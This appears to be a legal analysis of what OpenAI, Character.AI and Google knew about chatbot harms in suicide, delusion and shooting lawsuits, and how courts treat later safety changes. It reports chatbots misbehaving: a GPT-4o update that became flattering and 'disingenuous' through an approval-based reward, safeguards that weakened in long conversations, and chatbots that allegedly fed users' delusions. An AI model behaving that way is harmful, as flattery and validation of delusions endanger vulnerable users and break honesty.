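The Raines allege that OpenAI deliberately dismantled a safeguard to keep people talking. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told TIME that this was an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". OpenAI responded to the amended complaint by expressing sympathy for the family and citing safeguards such as crisis hotlines and reminders to take breaks.

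The Raines overstate the 2022 guidelines when they describe them as a ban on any discussion of suicide. The text quoted in their complaint concerns requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, and a boy who writes that he feels hopeless is not obviously requesting such content. The Raines also acknowledge that the Model Spec required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests, and that the February 2025 version prohibited it from encouraging or enabling self-harm. OpenAI can argue that it replaced a curt refusal with a kinder response. Many clinicians would agree that "I can't answer that" is a poor reply to someone in despair.

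Telling a model to stay with a suicidal user is risky when its safeguards weaken in long conversations, and the new rules look much worse if OpenAI already knew about this weakness. OpenAI's August 2025 post does not establish when it knew, because the company wrote only that it had "learned over time" about the problem. The Raines allege that internal data showed a sharp rise in mental health crises after May 2024, but they do so "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they believe but do not yet have evidence for. A dated internal report would be far more valuable to them than another comparison of the published rules.

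### The update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

OpenAI's fullest public account of a flaw in GPT-4o concerns an update released in late April 2025. Users soon complained that ChatGPT had become absurdly flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update after four days. According to theinnovationattorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, the company in its own analysis blamed a reward based on users' approval, which had weakened the main controls on the model's accuracy.

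In a longer post on 2 May, OpenAI added that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off before the release, and that it had no specific test for sycophancy. The company had launched the update anyway because its other tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good, and it called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's post is among the best evidence plaintiffs have, because in it the company itself describes a warning before the release. But the post falls far short of proving conscious disregard. The testers' concern was vague, the measurements were favorable, and OpenAI reversed its decision within days. A jury could reasonably conclude that the company launched carelessly but then responded responsibly.

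In explaining its April update, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". Lines and the Raines both quote this admission as though it described the whole period in which Lines and Adam Raine used the model. But OpenAI released the update about two weeks after Adam's death and about four weeks after Lines's suicide attempt, so neither could have used that version before he was harmed. Their lawyers would need evidence that earlier versions had the same flaw and that OpenAI knew it.

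The admission is much more useful to plaintiffs harmed after OpenAI made it. Brooks began the conversations behind his suit in May 2025, and Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother in August. By then OpenAI knew that rewarding users' approval could make a model flatter people, and it had promised to test for sycophancy. Lawyers for Brooks and for the two estates should ask for the results of those tests. If the results were bad and OpenAI kept GPT-4o in use anyway, it would struggle to present the April update as an isolated mistake. If they were good, OpenAI would have a strong answer to the claim that it ignored a known danger.

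### The Tumbler Ridge shooter's account

As far as the public record shows, OpenAI knew more about the Tumbler Ridge shooter than about any user in these cases who died by suicide. *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI flagged and banned her account in June 2025 after she had repeatedly described scenes of gun violence. Staff discussed whether to call the police, and the company decided not to. The Journal reported that about a dozen employees were involved and that some had urged their leaders to make the call.

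OpenAI has acknowledged that it banned the account and decided not to alert the police. The details of the debate come from a press report that relied on unnamed sources, so the plaintiffs will need the employees' messages and testimony to prove them. OpenAI said after the shooting that the account had not met its threshold for referral to the police, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm.

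OpenAI's internal debate about calling the police helps both sides on the question of what the company knew, which is separate from whether the law required the call. Staff would not have debated it unless they thought someone might be in danger, so OpenAI can hardly claim that nobody considered the risk. But OpenAI also took some care by having staff read the messages, debating the danger and closing the account, which makes it harder to prove that the company consciously disregarded the risk.

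Punitive damages depend largely on who made the decision and what that person had read. If a senior executive rejected a written recommendation to call the police, the plaintiffs would have a serious case. If a team manager applied the company's threshold in good faith, the plaintiffs would have to show that senior people knew the threshold was too high. OpenAI's knowledge that banned users often open new accounts could also matter, because it bears on whether anyone there believed the ban had ended the danger.

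According to 凤凰网, OpenAI filed its motion to dismiss weeks before the unredacted text became public on 7 December. The motion relies on the refusals and referrals in the transcript. These show what the software did automatically, not what the employees who read the account believed in June 2025.

### What people at Character.AI and Google said and wrote

To argue that Character.AI's founders knew of the dangers, Megan Garcia starts with their time at Google, where Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked on a chatbot called LaMDA. In *LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications* (2022), they and their colleagues warned that people might attribute a personality to such a system, and that someone could misuse it to deceive or manipulate them. The paper appeared about eight months before Character.AI opened to the public. It is strong evidence that the founders knew people could mistake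 a chatbot for more than a program. However, it discusses deliberate misuse by others, while Garcia blamed the product's normal operation.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Google executives had refused to release the pair's chatbot because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Shazeer later told an interviewer that there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun". He may have been complaining about cautious managers who feared embarrassment, which is a different danger from a child's death. A lawyer could present the remark as a confession that he left Google to escape its safety rules, but the first reading is at least as plausible.

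A remark Shazeer made on a podcast in 2023 is more useful. He predicted that the technology would be "super, super helpful to a lot of people who are lonely or depressed". He was praising his product, but also acknowledging that vulnerable people would use it. After that, Character Technologies could not plausibly argue that a depressed user was unforeseeable. After Garcia sued, the company said it was heartbroken by her son's death and took users' safety very seriously, and it announced new protections for minors.

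Google maintained in *Garcia* that it was a separate company and had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's technology. Judge Conway nevertheless let Garcia pursue a claim that Google had aided Character Technologies, because Garcia had plausibly alleged that Google knew about the dangers. That ruling was on the allegations alone, and because the case settled, no jury will decide whether Google knew about them.

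A leaked document may matter more in Gavalas. The New York Times reported in August 2023 that Google's AI safety experts had warned executives in December 2022 about people taking life advice from AI. They wrote that users could suffer "diminished health and well-being" and a "loss of agency", and that some who became too dependent might think the technology was sentient. Almost three years later, Jonathan Gavalas allegedly came to believe that Gemini was sentient. Google told the newspaper that isolated samples of evaluation data did not represent its product plans.

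The warning should help Joel Gavalas's lawyers greatly in proving that the harm was foreseeable, since it describes the alleged harm closely and went to senior people. To win punitive damages, they would still have to show what Google did next. If Google built safeguards against this danger and they failed, the warning is evidence that the company took the problem seriously. If nobody acted on the warning before Google gave Gemini a lifelike voice, it becomes the most damaging document in the case.

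### Insiders in the state complaints

The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 rely on whistleblowers and other insiders. As Bernard and Hendrix describe the complaints, these insiders indicate that OpenAI should be aware of the dangers in its products but keeps releasing models without enough testing. The states also allege that OpenAI failed to keep a pledge to give safety research a larger share of its computing power. The Raines, too, point to a shortage of computing power for safety work, quoting Jan Leike, who had helped lead a safety team and wrote when he resigned that it was sometimes "struggling for compute".

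Leike criticized OpenAI under his own name and had first-hand knowledge, which makes him a much better source than an anonymous employee. His team's shortage of computing power is good evidence that OpenAI broke a public promise. But the team worked on keeping future, far more capable systems under human control, so the shortage does little to show that anyone at OpenAI knew GPT-4o was harming teenagers.

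The eight complaints are also weaker evidence than eight independent ones would be, because the states share outside lawyers and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the filings.

Florida's earlier suit has similar weaknesses. PBS's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Attorney General James Uthmeier said OpenAI had suppressed internal safety warnings. But in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and pleads everything else on information and belief. The complaint quotes an unnamed board member's harsh description of Altman from The New Yorker, and 2017 writings in which OpenAI executives discussed becoming a for-profit company. Those writings may show that OpenAI's leaders wanted money, but they predate ChatGPT by five years.

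The states can win with less proof of knowledge than a family needs for punitive damages. Florida's consumer protection statute allows civil penalties when a company knew or should have known its conduct was deceptive. In a similar case, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million after the state argued that Meta had told the public its platforms were safe for children while knowing they were not, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

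OpenAI told the eight states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, listed parental controls, break reminders and protections suited to users' ages (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026)). These describe the present product, but the states will want to know what OpenAI knew when it made its earlier promises to parents.

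### Later safety changes as evidence

OpenAI introduced most of the protections on Pusateri's list after families had begun to sue. American courts usually don't admit safety measures added later as proof of fault, because companies would have a reason to leave dangerous products unchanged if every improvement could count against them.

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars plaintiffs from using a company's later safety measures to prove negligence or a product defect. Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code bars them only as proof of "negligence or culpable conduct", and in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the California Supreme Court held that the section does not apply to strict product liability claims. The court reasoned that a company selling a product to thousands of people will fix a defect anyway, because leaving it in place would invite many more lawsuits. It applied the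 same reasoning to later warnings in *Schelbauer v. Butler Manufacturing* (1984).

Lines's lawyers allege that OpenAI improved ChatGPT's handling of distressed users in October 2025, and that when Lines then asked to speak with God, GPT-4o declined to impersonate a divine being. They argue that OpenAI could therefore have prevented his delusions all along. A California judge could admit evidence of the change on his strict liability claims and tell jurors to ignore it when deciding negligence. His lawyers would have trouble using it to prove conscious disregard, because section 1151 of the state's Evidence Code also bars evidence of later fixes when it is offered to prove "culpable conduct".

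Whether a safety measure counts as "later" depends on the plaintiff, because the rule protects only changes made after the injury at issue.

| Change | Date | Came after the harm to | Came before the harm to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update | April 2025 | Adam Raine, Michael Lines | Suzanne Adams, Stein-Erik Soelberg |
| OpenAI added parental controls | September 2025 | Adam Raine | Mathias Habib |
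| Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors | November 2025 | Sewell Setzer | Any minor harmed since |
| OpenAI revised its rules on reporting users to the police | After the February 2026 shooting | The Tumbler Ridge victims | Victims of any later attack |

Because the 2025 changes came before Mathias died in April 2026, his father can use them freely to show what OpenAI knew by then. He can also use a post of 14 October 2025 by Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns and could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". If OpenAI loosened a protection that would have helped Mathias, the post shows that Altman was thinking about the danger at the time. OpenAI can respond that Altman also wrote that it had mitigated the serious problems, so the case would depend on whether he had good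 reason to believe that.

A plaintiff may use a later safety measure to prove that a disputed safer design was feasible, or to contradict a witness who claims that the old product was as safe as it could be. Judges allow the second use only narrowly, since almost any defence of a product could otherwise make the evidence admissible. Many federal courts also admit evidence of changes required by law, because excluding it would not encourage companies to act voluntarily. The break reminders that California has required for minors on companion chatbots since January 2026 could qualify.

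Many federal courts also distinguish safety measures from investigations into what went wrong. OpenAI's August 2025 statement that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations describes a problem, so the Raines can probably use it even to prove negligence. Admissibility is harder for the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs to establish, because OpenAI told the Canadian government after the shooting that under its revised rules it would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. A judge could treat this as an analysis of the earlier decision and admit it, or as part of the new policy and exclude it.

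A company may want the jury to hear about its improvements. OpenAI can offer the protections on Pusateri's list as evidence that the states do not need a court order to change ChatGPT, or that a jury has no reason to punish the company. It would then find it hard to object if the other side asked why teenagers had used ChatGPT for almost three years before OpenAI introduced parental controls.
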